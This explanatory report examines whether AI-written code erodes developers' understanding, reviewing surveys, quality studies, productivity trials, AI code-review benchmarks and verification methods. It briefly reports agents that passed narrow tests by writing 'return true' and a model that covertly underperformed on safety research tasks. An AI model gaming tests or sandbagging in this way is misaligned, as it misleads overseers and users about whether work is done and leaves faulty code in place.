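Knowing who is responsible for code helps its users, but it doesn't help the responsible person find the fault. According to Kerner, 48% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said that when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, the person who requested the change is accountable, while 14% chose the person who approved it. The person who requested the change may never have seen the code. One focus-group participant doubted that people would accept one person being responsible for a huge system, and suggested that either the AI's supplier should pay for damage or the company should employ enough staff to oversee it properly.

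The focus group is more useful for these arguments than as evidence about teams that work with agents all day. Of the 18 participants who returned a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and half used AI tools only weekly or occasionally.

### What surveys say about felt understanding

In the LeadDev survey, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Many reviewers would probably say the same about a colleague's code, so that answer alone doesn't show that AI has reduced their understanding.

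In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, a worrying 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. These answers suit CodeRabbit's commercial interest. They are also opinions about understanding, and a test of understanding might give different results.

Managers report similar worries. Augment Code (2026), which sells AI coding tools, surveyed 219 engineering leaders and found that 55% were concerned or very concerned about losing shared understanding of their codebase. Their concern doesn't show that the loss has happened. The company started the survey after hearing similar complaints from other leaders, and it acknowledges that its sample leans towards keen AI users.

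The research firm Coleman Parkes ran another survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. That agrees with what many developers say in interviews, but it also helps Undo sell its products, so the survey adds little to the other evidence.

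### How is this different from legacy code?

Companies had code that nobody understood long before AI. *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried* (Deslandes, 2026) describes the business of Undo, which dates from 2005, as dealing with expensive bugs in 30-year-old code whose authors nobody can find. Developers call old code they inherit "legacy code". Agent-written code can leave a team in much the same position, though in a different way.

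| | Legacy code | Agent-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Usually builds up over years or decades | Can build up within months |
| Speed at which understanding is lost | Fades as people forget or leave | May be missing from the first day |
| Recorded reasons | Scattered across documents, messages and people's memories | In prompts and session logs, if the team keeps them |
| Whether anyone ever understood it | Usually the author, at least in part | Possibly nobody |

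An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that AI-generated code at one organisation had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. Lines of code are a crude measure, and the interviewee couldn't tell how much value the extra lines added. But a team that could slowly get to know an inherited system can't do the same with one that grows this fast.

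Speed also affects which code the team fails to understand. Much legacy code runs for years without anyone changing it, so by Ahmad's definition it may create little comprehension debt. New features are more likely to need changes soon, while users are still finding problems with them. Old code has also had years of use in which people could find and fix its faults, unlike the shop's new payment feature.

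It is less clear that the reasons behind AI-generated code are recorded any worse than those behind human-written code. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues argues that when a senior engineer leaves, their understanding survives in memory, notes and messages, but when an AI session ends, the knowledge in it "is simply gone". This exaggerates the contrast, because human programmers leave many of their reasons unwritten, and a team can save everything the developer and the agent wrote to each other. Some focus-group participants also had AI write records of design decisions that agents could consult in later sessions. A saved session shows what the developer asked for, but it may not explain why the agent chose a particular design.

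Agent-written code differs from legacy code mainly in that nobody may ever have understood it. The author of a legacy program usually had to understand it well enough to make it work, and a new team can sometimes ask that person or someone who worked with them. After the author leaves, some of their understanding may survive in the program's structure, as it did for about ten years in Naur's compiler. When an agent wrote the code, the listed author of a change may know no more about it than the colleague who asks.

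This difference is one of degree, because developers have always copied code they didn't understand. It also matters less as code ages. Once the author of a 30-year-old program can't be reached, their past understanding is of little practical use unless they left good notes or a clear design.

AI may also help teams understand old code. Participants in the focus group used it to analyse legacy systems and reconstruct design documentation. A team could therefore reduce its comprehension debt in old code while adding to it in new code.

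## Do software quality and delivery time show the damage?

If AI output is damaging developers' judgement, their software should contain more defects, become more complex and take longer to change. Code did become more complex in open-source projects that adopted AI tools. But in a controlled experiment, developers were not measurably slower at extending code written with AI, and the best-known evidence that AI slows developers down is out of date.

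### Why quality is an indirect measure of judgement

The number of faults that reach users depends on how many the code initially contains and how many of them people catch. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Faults in every 100 changes | Share reviewers catch | Faults that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Better AI, worse reviewers | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
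| Worse AI, equally good reviewers | 20 | 60% | 8 |

In the second row, reviewers have become much worse at finding faults, but users encounter less than half as many as before. In the third, users encounter twice as many, although reviewers are as good as they were. The second row is plausible because models have improved greatly since 2024. So flat revert rates at the company that tried to double its output don't rule out a decline in its reviewers' judgement.

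### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it. The study dates each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file.

SonarQube, a code analysis tool, scanned each project's code every month. It issues a warning when a passage looks unreliable, insecure or hard to maintain, though some warnings are false alarms. It also calculates a complexity score meant to reflect how hard the code is to understand.

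| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in speed was brief, with commits up by about 55% in the first month, 15% in the second, and no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

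A second analysis adjusted for how much each codebase had grown, and found that Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. Most of the extra warnings seem to come from more code rather than worse code, but developers still have more code to understand.

The same analysis suggests complexity slows later work. According to the paper, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but the paper's own estimate implies a cut of about 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). By that estimate, a 41.6% rise in complexity would cut lines added by about 22%.

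This isn't nearly enough to cancel the early gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects did add code faster in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, but developers may simply have edited those files when they were busy.

The researchers did not measure anyone's understanding, and half the projects had three contributors or fewer. Projects in the comparison group could have used other AI tools, so the study doesn't compare AI with no AI. But its main result seems to hold for other agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design to study projects after their first pull request from an agent, and found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

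More code doesn't always bring the same loss of quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that quality fell most in projects with the least developed practices for using AI, although the number of lines added rose by 48% in those projects and by 69% in better-organised ones. The better-organised projects may have had more careful developers from the start. The share of duplicated lines still rose by 31% in the group with the most advanced practices, which probably used agents most heavily.

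### An experiment that found no penalty

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether code written with AI is harder for people to change. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to a small Java application for finding recipes, 39 of them with AI and 37 without. The researchers then gave each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs at random and asked them to extend it without AI. About 95% of the 151 participants were professionals.

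| Results for the second developers | Extending code written with AI | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of the code that tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, but the median times don't depend on that score and don't show a penalty either.

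The experiment could have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI could still have made the code take about a fifth longer to extend. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If confusing code made some of the others give up, the results would understate the harm.

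### How both findings can hold

The experiment involved much less code than the Cursor study. Among the first developers, those who used AI added a median of 123 lines, compared with 166 for those who didn't. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one of them added 10,788, though about 90% of those were comments, tests and a large styling library. Most of the second developers had to understand one modest feature, whereas the projects that adopted Cursor had accumulated months of changes, which can be hard to follow as a whole.

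The tools also differed. The most common ones in the experiment were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. The Cursor study covered a tool that could edit many files at once and later became able to work through a task by itself.

A higher complexity score may not slow people down much. He and colleagues acknowledge that such scores were designed for human-written code and may penalise some AI-written patterns too heavily.

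Most importantly, the second developers were all new to the code. When a team writes its code by hand, the people who extend it often wrote it themselves or can ask those who did. The experiment removed this advantage from both groups, so it tested the code and not its owners' understanding of it. To measure comprehension debt, the researchers would have needed to bring the first developers back to extend their own programs. Borg and colleagues warn that organisations could build up cognitive debt even if AI adds no technical debt to their code.

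### Do developers soon rewrite AI-written code?

Developers who merge code they don't understand might soon have to rewrite it. The analytics company GitClear has reported a rise in "code churn", the changing or deleting of recently added lines, and suggested that AI was a cause.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. In their earlier analysis of the same pull requests, 9.6% of human-written lines changed within two weeks, compared with 8.3% of lines from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, and 12.0% of lines from Devin, which works more independently.

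The researchers then analysed the data in 88 ways, for example by counting lines or whole pull requests. Code from the supervised agents tended to last longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. But one commit can rewrite a thousand lines in the same project, so those lines aren't a thousand separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, a difference remained in only three analyses, which is no more than they would expect by chance.

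Why code is changed may matter more than how often. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code was changed about as often as human code, but 49% more often to fix defects. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

A low rate of change isn't always a good sign either. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files written by AI changed less often than files written by people, but this could be because few people used the AI files or because developers struggled to understand them. The online shop's split-payment code will look stable if its developers are afraid to touch it. Rewriting the code after a week doesn't necessarily mean a developer failed to understand it, since they may have seen its problems clearly.

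### Is AI slowing developers down?

METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is often cited as evidence that the volume of AI-generated code harms developers' understanding and judgement. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

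The slowdown METR first measured may no longer hold. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new developers 4% less. The intervals ranged from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither group's result rules out no effect.

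Selection bias weakened the follow-up. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

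METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

Newer results leave the size of the gain uncertain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

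METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests better models are still speeding people up, but nobody in the comparison worked without AI.

Finishing tasks faster doesn't always mean a company delivers more. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, adopting agents raised the number of lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The items don't seem to have become larger. Chen and Stratton blame the backlog in code review, which could slow delivery even if every reviewer's judgement were perfect.

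These timings don't measure whether developers understood their code, and any problems caused by not understanding it will show up in later tasks. The developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, which is different from misjudging code.

### Vendors' counts of defects

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) is the source of a popular claim that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code. The company compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI involvement with 150 that didn't. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second.

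CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result, as it did with the survey it sponsored. It also used its own list of issues, which includes untidy formatting and inconsistent names as well as security flaws. The largest gap was in readability, where AI-written pull requests had more than three times as many issues. Logic and correctness problems, which matter more to users, were 75% more common.

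The comparison is per pull request, not per line, so if the AI-written ones were longer, they would contain more issues even with equally good code. CodeRabbit also couldn't confirm who wrote the code, and assumed that a pull request with no sign of AI was human-written. Some of those probably contained AI-written code, which would tend to make the measured gap too small if such code is worse.

Even a perfect count of the problems in submitted code would be weak evidence about judgement, because a careful reviewer could have caught all 10.83 of them, and the count doesn't measure the share that reviewers missed.

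Counts of incidents (failures in software already in use) come closer to measuring what reviewers miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a May 2026 report by the analytics vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros AI found that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying, because bugs per developer would rise even with unchanged quality if each developer produced more code.

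Another vendor, Cortex, found that pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%, according to CodeRabbit and ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. Together, these imply about 48% more incidents per author. But a year-on-year comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and each pull request may also have become larger. If pull requests grew in size by as much as at the company that tried to double its output, incidents per line of code fell.

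## Do people still need to understand the code if AI can review and repair it?

Developers can leave some AI-written code unread, especially when they can check its behaviour against a precise standard and a mistake would do little harm. But AI reviewers still miss many bugs, and somebody has to decide what the software should do and take responsibility when it fails.

### The case for not reading code

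Few programmers still read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, predicted that language models would eventually turn English into code just as reliably. Manton (2026), in *Read the code*, quotes and disagrees with the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who thinks that "these agents are the new compilers" and that people will stop reviewing the agents' code too.

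Some developers already use AI-generated code with little or no human review. The AI team at StrongDM, which makes access-management software, forbids people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that agents do both, working from specifications and realistic scenarios of customers using the product. *Software 2.0* describes a tool for analysing computer commands that has been in production for months, though Stannard rarely reviews its code. Stannard adds that most projects lack the properties that make this possible. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said he always accepted AI's changes without reading them, but *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) points out that he later wrote a serious project by hand.

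*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for handing most code review to AI. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects and explaining changes to the team, faster and more cheaply than people can. He proposes that one agent review another's work, with a person stepping in only for high-risk or unusual changes. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", so he wants machines to verify the code that machines write.

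For this argument to hold, AI reviewers only have to do better than the review people actually do, which at the company that tried to double its output was often approval without comment. And if code turns out badly, an agent can rewrite it from the specification and tests.

The rule leaves out the option of producing less code. It also can't remove people entirely, because someone has to decide what each new feature should do, no matter how fast the code is checked.

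### Is a coding agent like a compiler?

Critics often object that a language model, unlike a compiler, may write different code for the same request. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers routinely build with unpredictable components. He is right that randomness isn't the main problem, since an agent that misread a request the same way every time would be predictable but still wrong.

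The more important difference is that a compiler preserves the program's meaning. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that a programming language defines what each statement means, and that a compiler may change how the computer carries out the program but not what the program does. English has no such definitions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) notes that task descriptions are often ambiguous or incomplete, so several programs that behave differently may fit the same description equally well.

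Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to "handle the case where the second card fails". The resulting code might refund the first card and close the order, or it might keep the first payment and ask for a different second card. The blogger Alperen Keles argues that even a model that never made mistakes would have to make such choices, and the developer might not notice them until later. If an agent regenerates the code from the same request, it might choose differently after customers and colleagues have come to rely on the first choice.

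Even existing code may not fully record what its author wanted. Trail of Bits, a security company, gave three leading models of late 2025 a function in the language C that adds 1 to a whole number, and asked them to translate it into Python. All three wrote the obvious translation. But whole numbers in C have a maximum, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program goes past it, whereas Python's numbers keep growing. The translation breaks none of C's rules, but the original programmer may have relied on what one compiler did when the number passed the maximum.

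Compilers also have a long track record. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes them as products of a software community and not just pieces of code. Thousands of programmers use the same compiler, so one of them will probably find a fault and report it. The shop's payment code is new, and only the shop's customers will use it.

The analogy works better if people write precise specifications. In *Djinnlang* (2026), an experimental programming language, the programmer writes an unambiguous specification, and a language model writes the code and proofs that it meets the specification. A separate program checks the proofs and sends failures back to the model. The paper argues that people would then almost never need to read the generated code. They would still have to write the specification, which is much closer to programming than to asking for a feature in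 English.

### How wrong code can pass every test

Suppose the shop decides to refund the first card whenever the second one fails. The agent mistakenly writes code that refunds half the order total, and every test uses a $100 order split equally between the cards.

| Charged to the first card | Correct refund | Refund from the agent's code | Covered by a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 | Yes |
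| $70 | $70 | $50 | No |
| $30 | $30 | $50 | No |

A shop's code can pass every test even though the shop keeps $20 of one customer's money and gives another customer $20 too much. A test with an unequal split would catch this mistake, but tests can't cover every possible case.

Agents often produce code with this kind of problem. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 attempts by a small model to fix problems in existing software. Even when the agent had tested the right part of the project and its tests had passed, 28% of the fixes failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In *PatchBench* (2026), which measures how well agents repair security flaws, only 63.4% of repairs on average passed checks that the software still worked properly on harmless inputs.

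METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that human maintainers would reject about half of the AI agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code failed, since a maintainer may reject working code because it is badly organised. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

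Agents can also pass a narrow test without doing the work, as StrongDM's agents sometimes did by writing "return true". The team now often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase, runs its software against copies of services such as Slack, and has AI estimate how often a user would be satisfied. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the AI that judges the software may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote it.

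Checking code is easier when there is an independent source of correct answers. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a reliable million-line program that AI had translated from one programming language to another. The AI's version could be compared with the original. The shop has no older split-payment feature to compare with the new one.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

The October 2026 paper *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested how well AI agents reviewed 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agents were not told that there was a bug, and they ranked their comments by importance. The table shows how often one of an agent's top five comments identified the bug.

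| Model | Bugs people had found before merging | Bugs people had found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The average for the two kinds of bug rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so current models probably do even better. An Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

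The last column is good evidence for using AI reviewers, because those bugs had got past whatever checks people made before merging. It doesn't support removing people, though, because they found half of the bugs in the benchmark before merging. Adding Opus 5 to the human reviewers would have raised the share caught from 50% to 82%, while replacing the human reviewers with Opus 5 would have raised it to 72%.

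Agents did worse on pull requests that were large, mixed several kinds of change, or were meant to fix another bug. They also struggled when the changed lines alone didn't reveal the problem. On another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, which would inflate the results on that code.

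Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code and sometimes trusted people's descriptions of it. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior.

Scoring agents on bugs that people have found is an incomplete test, because nobody knows how many others remain in the same code, and those may be the hardest to notice. The scores also don't count false alarms, so an agent could get full marks for a review with one correct comment and four useless ones. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, a strength that is easy to undervalue when counting bugs.

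Monperrus accepts that an agent may miss the same flaws it tends to write, and suggests using several independent agents, possibly based on different models. The benchmark included a similar test, which pooled reviews from three different models. Compared with one of those models alone, the pooled reviews caught 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs found before merging and 3.8 points more of those found afterwards, at over three times the cost. Pooling three reviews from the same model did slightly better. Monperrus would require all the agents to agree before approving a change, so this doesn't test his exact proposal, but the results suggest that using different models doesn't remove most blind spots.

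Reviewers may also have to consider whether an agent is doing its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Where agents struggle to understand code

An agent that maintains code no person understands needs to understand the code itself. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 programming tasks of increasing size, such as deleting unused code or passing a new value through a chain of functions. Eight language models without tools got worse as the tasks grew. Six agents that could search files and run code, built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often stayed nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell mainly when they had to follow up to 200 instructions at once.

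The researchers then gave the agents two sections of code that did almost the same calculations, but with different variable names, line order and arithmetic. The agents had to move everything equivalent into one shared section and leave only the real differences. As each section grew from five lines to 200, the agents became less accurate. They also spent far more effort analysing the code, while the effort they spent editing it grew much less. They did better when the variable names matched, which suggests that they relied partly on names to work out what the code did.

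In over 90% of cases the program still behaved correctly, and in most failures the agent left duplicate code that it should have merged. Tests would not detect the duplication, but it would make later changes harder.

The evidence that understanding is a bottleneck on real software is weaker. In a benchmark of real GitHub problems, agents that took more steps to read and analyse code succeeded slightly less often (correlation −0.20), as did agents that edited more lines (−0.16). Both correlations are weak, and harder problems could cause both the extra reading and the failures. Opus 4.7 also handled the 50-line version of the merging task with little trouble, so newer models may cope with much larger versions.

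### What types and proofs can guarantee

Automated verification can go further than running tests. A type system checks that each value is of the right kind, so that a program doesn't add a customer's name to a price. This check still misses many mistakes. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes a function that should add 1 to a whole number but subtracts 1. The type checker accepts it because the result is still a whole number.

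A formal proof is a computer-checked mathematical argument that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A proof that the refund always equals the charge to the first card would rule out the shop's mistake with unequal splits, provided the other software worked as assumed.

De Moura, the chief architect of the proof language Lean, argues that AI is making such proofs practical for ordinary software. In one experiment, AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing data of up to a gigabyte always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had an AI agent try to break the result with over 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a bug in an unverified part and another in the software that Lean programs run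 on.

But a proof is only as useful as its specification. The zlib theorem by itself would also be true of a "compressor" that never made a file smaller. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding two mistakes in the mathematical specification behind verified cryptographic code, though it was in a dispute with the code's developers. Proof checkers can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a false proof. Lean's developers have fixed it, and according to Computer Things, verified code goes wrong much more often for other reasons.

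De Moura thinks writing a specification is easier than writing efficient code, and that AI can explain the specification in plain language to people who can't read it. This seems right for compression, where everyone agrees what the result should be. It is less clearly right for the shop, where someone must choose between refunding the first card and keeping the order open. An AI can describe both options, but the choice depends on what the shop wants to offer its customers.

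### What somebody still has to understand

A person can understand software well without knowing every line.

| Kind of understanding | Example from the online shop | How far can AI and automated checks replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lines | How the code adds up the two charges | Often, if the specification is precise |
| Intent | Whether a failed second card should cancel the order | They can suggest options, but the shop has to choose |
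| Architecture | Which features assume that every order has one payment | Partly, since an agent can search for them but may miss some |
| Failure modes | What happens if the connection drops after the first charge | Partly, since tests can simulate failures that somebody has thought of |

In an incident that Trail of Bits describes, tests exposed a bad repair by Claude, but knowledge of how the system worked helped find the real cause. The company's plagiarism detector had crashed, and Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output. The tool's author hadn't looked at that function for months and at first found Claude's explanation plausible. After tests failed, the author, who knew that the tool's inputs could never cause the problem Claude had diagnosed, traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in capital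 letters.

Some decisions also need a person who is accountable for them. Stanford Law School points out that the law has assumed that somebody looked at the work. If security software fails and nobody has read its code, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company selling the software is liable. Naming a responsible person isn't enough if that person can't explain how the software might fail.

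Monperrus and the benchmark's researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and disagree mainly about how many changes need human approval. Monperrus would keep it for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where the law requires a named person. The researchers would allow unsupervised merging only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and leave the final decision on anything important to an accountable human.

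Somebody also has to recognise which changes those are. A small change to how the shop rounds prices might look routine, but it could make the two card charges total one cent more than the order.

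## Which working practices preserve understanding?

Making people explain AI-written code before they can use it has the strongest experimental support, but that support comes from a single study of novices. Other ways of slowing people down have not measurably improved what they learned. Most of the advice for professional teams, such as reviewing an agent's plan before its code, is sensible but untested.

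### Explaining code before using it

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "Explanation Gate" on 78 students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. The gate is a metacognitive script, a set of prompts that makes people examine their own understanding. Participants had 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university courses, with a toolkit they had never used professionally. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the gate, which required them to explain each sizeable piece of generated code before adding it.

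A different AI model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. To pass, participants had to explain how the parts of the code worked together, such as why the app waits for the database before updating the list of courses. Those who failed got guiding questions and tried again, and they needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then took away the AI and put a bug in each participant's program. The app no longer waited for the database to confirm a choice, so a chosen course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

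| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time building the app | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Average share of checks the app passed | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes, a third of the time people took with unrestricted AI. Of those who used it, 72% at first called it annoying or an obstacle. But the share who could repair their own program rose from 23% to 62%. Because the groups were small, the true gain could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

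The experiment probably overstates the gate's benefit. The gate's question was always about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the app is holding), and the bug was a faulty state update. The gate might have helped less with a bug elsewhere in the code. People with the gate also spent about twice as long thinking about the code, so some of the benefit might have come from the compulsory pause rather than from explaining the code. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate might burden experts without helping them, as research on the expertise reversal effect would predict for familiar code.

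### Other ways of slowing people down

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares seven ways to make students engage with generated code, including retyping it, reordering scrambled lines and finding planted errors. In the first experiment, 82 students solved four problems with AI and then two similar ones without it. Those who had to work out each step before seeing its code did best, averaging 58%, compared with 32% for students who received the code and an explanation. With only ten or eleven students per technique, the difference was not statistically significant.

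In the second experiment, 42 other students each tried revised versions of two techniques, as well as simply receiving the code and an explanation.

| | Code and explanation only | Describe each step before seeing its code | Predict values, then explain the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |
| Average workload, out of 100 | 59 | 60 | 67 |
| Average later score without AI | 58% | 55% | 64% |
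| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The differences in later scores could again be due to chance, and the technique that did best in the first experiment now came last. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour it because students' confidence matched their scores better when they used it. But a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and the researchers did not test whether it was reliably higher than 0.16.

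Students also disliked some of the techniques. One student called retyping code "extremely annoying", and planted errors confused several. Fifteen of the 42 were reluctant to use the prediction technique, mostly because it took so long. Developers who dislike a tool this much will probably switch it off.

The two studies may disagree because Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired code they had just explained, while Kazemitabaar's students wrote or completed programs similar to ones they had studied. Explaining code may help people understand that code without teaching them much they can apply to other code. Students in Kazemitabaar's comparison group also got a full explanation and advice to move on only once they felt they understood the code, so they were harder to outperform than a group that could accept all the code without reading it.

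### A map of the project

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a live map of the project that appears beside the agent's chat and doesn't block developers from continuing. Boxes show what the software does, and arrows show how the parts work together. The map highlights whatever the agent has just changed. Sixteen people with two to ten years of programming experience used an agent to extend a text-formatting library in three tasks, each building on the last. Half of them had the map.

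Everyone's code passed all the tests, but neither group understood it well. The median comprehension score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. People with the map tended to earn more points for explaining how parts were related and fewer for locating code, though both differences could be due to chance. They could still see the map during the comprehension test, so they may have read some answers off it. That would be useful at work, but it doesn't show that they remembered how the system fits together.

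The clearest difference was in speed. People without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it slowed by only 0.4 minutes. Map users reported slightly more mental demand and trusted the agent a little less. Yet all eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, so the map may help people find their way around without making them more careful.

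### Habits associated with better understanding

Among the participants with unrestricted AI in Sankaranarayanan's study, the six who repaired the bug had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations, while those who failed had averaged 0.4. In earlier studies, people who returned to the code often or accepted an agent's edits one file at a time also tended to understand more. Balepur and colleagues suggest training agents to write readable code and to discourage users from pasting in requirements.

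Some of the link between working habits and understanding may exist because better programmers choose better habits. Suppose 30 of 100 developers are strong programmers, and 80% of them can repair a certain bug, compared with 20% of the other 70. Suppose also that 25 of the strong programmers and 10 of the others generate code in small portions, and that this habit doesn't affect anyone's ability to repair the bug. About 63% of the developers with the habit will repair it, compared with 25% of those without. Interest in the task or a looser deadline could produce a similar gap.

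The experiment with the gate gives some reason to think that engaging with explanations itself helps, because it made people explain code whether or not they would have chosen to. But participants gave explanations rather than asking for them. The case for working in small portions and checking frequently still rests mainly on arguments about cognitive load and on comparisons between people who chose different habits.

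### What researchers and companies recommend

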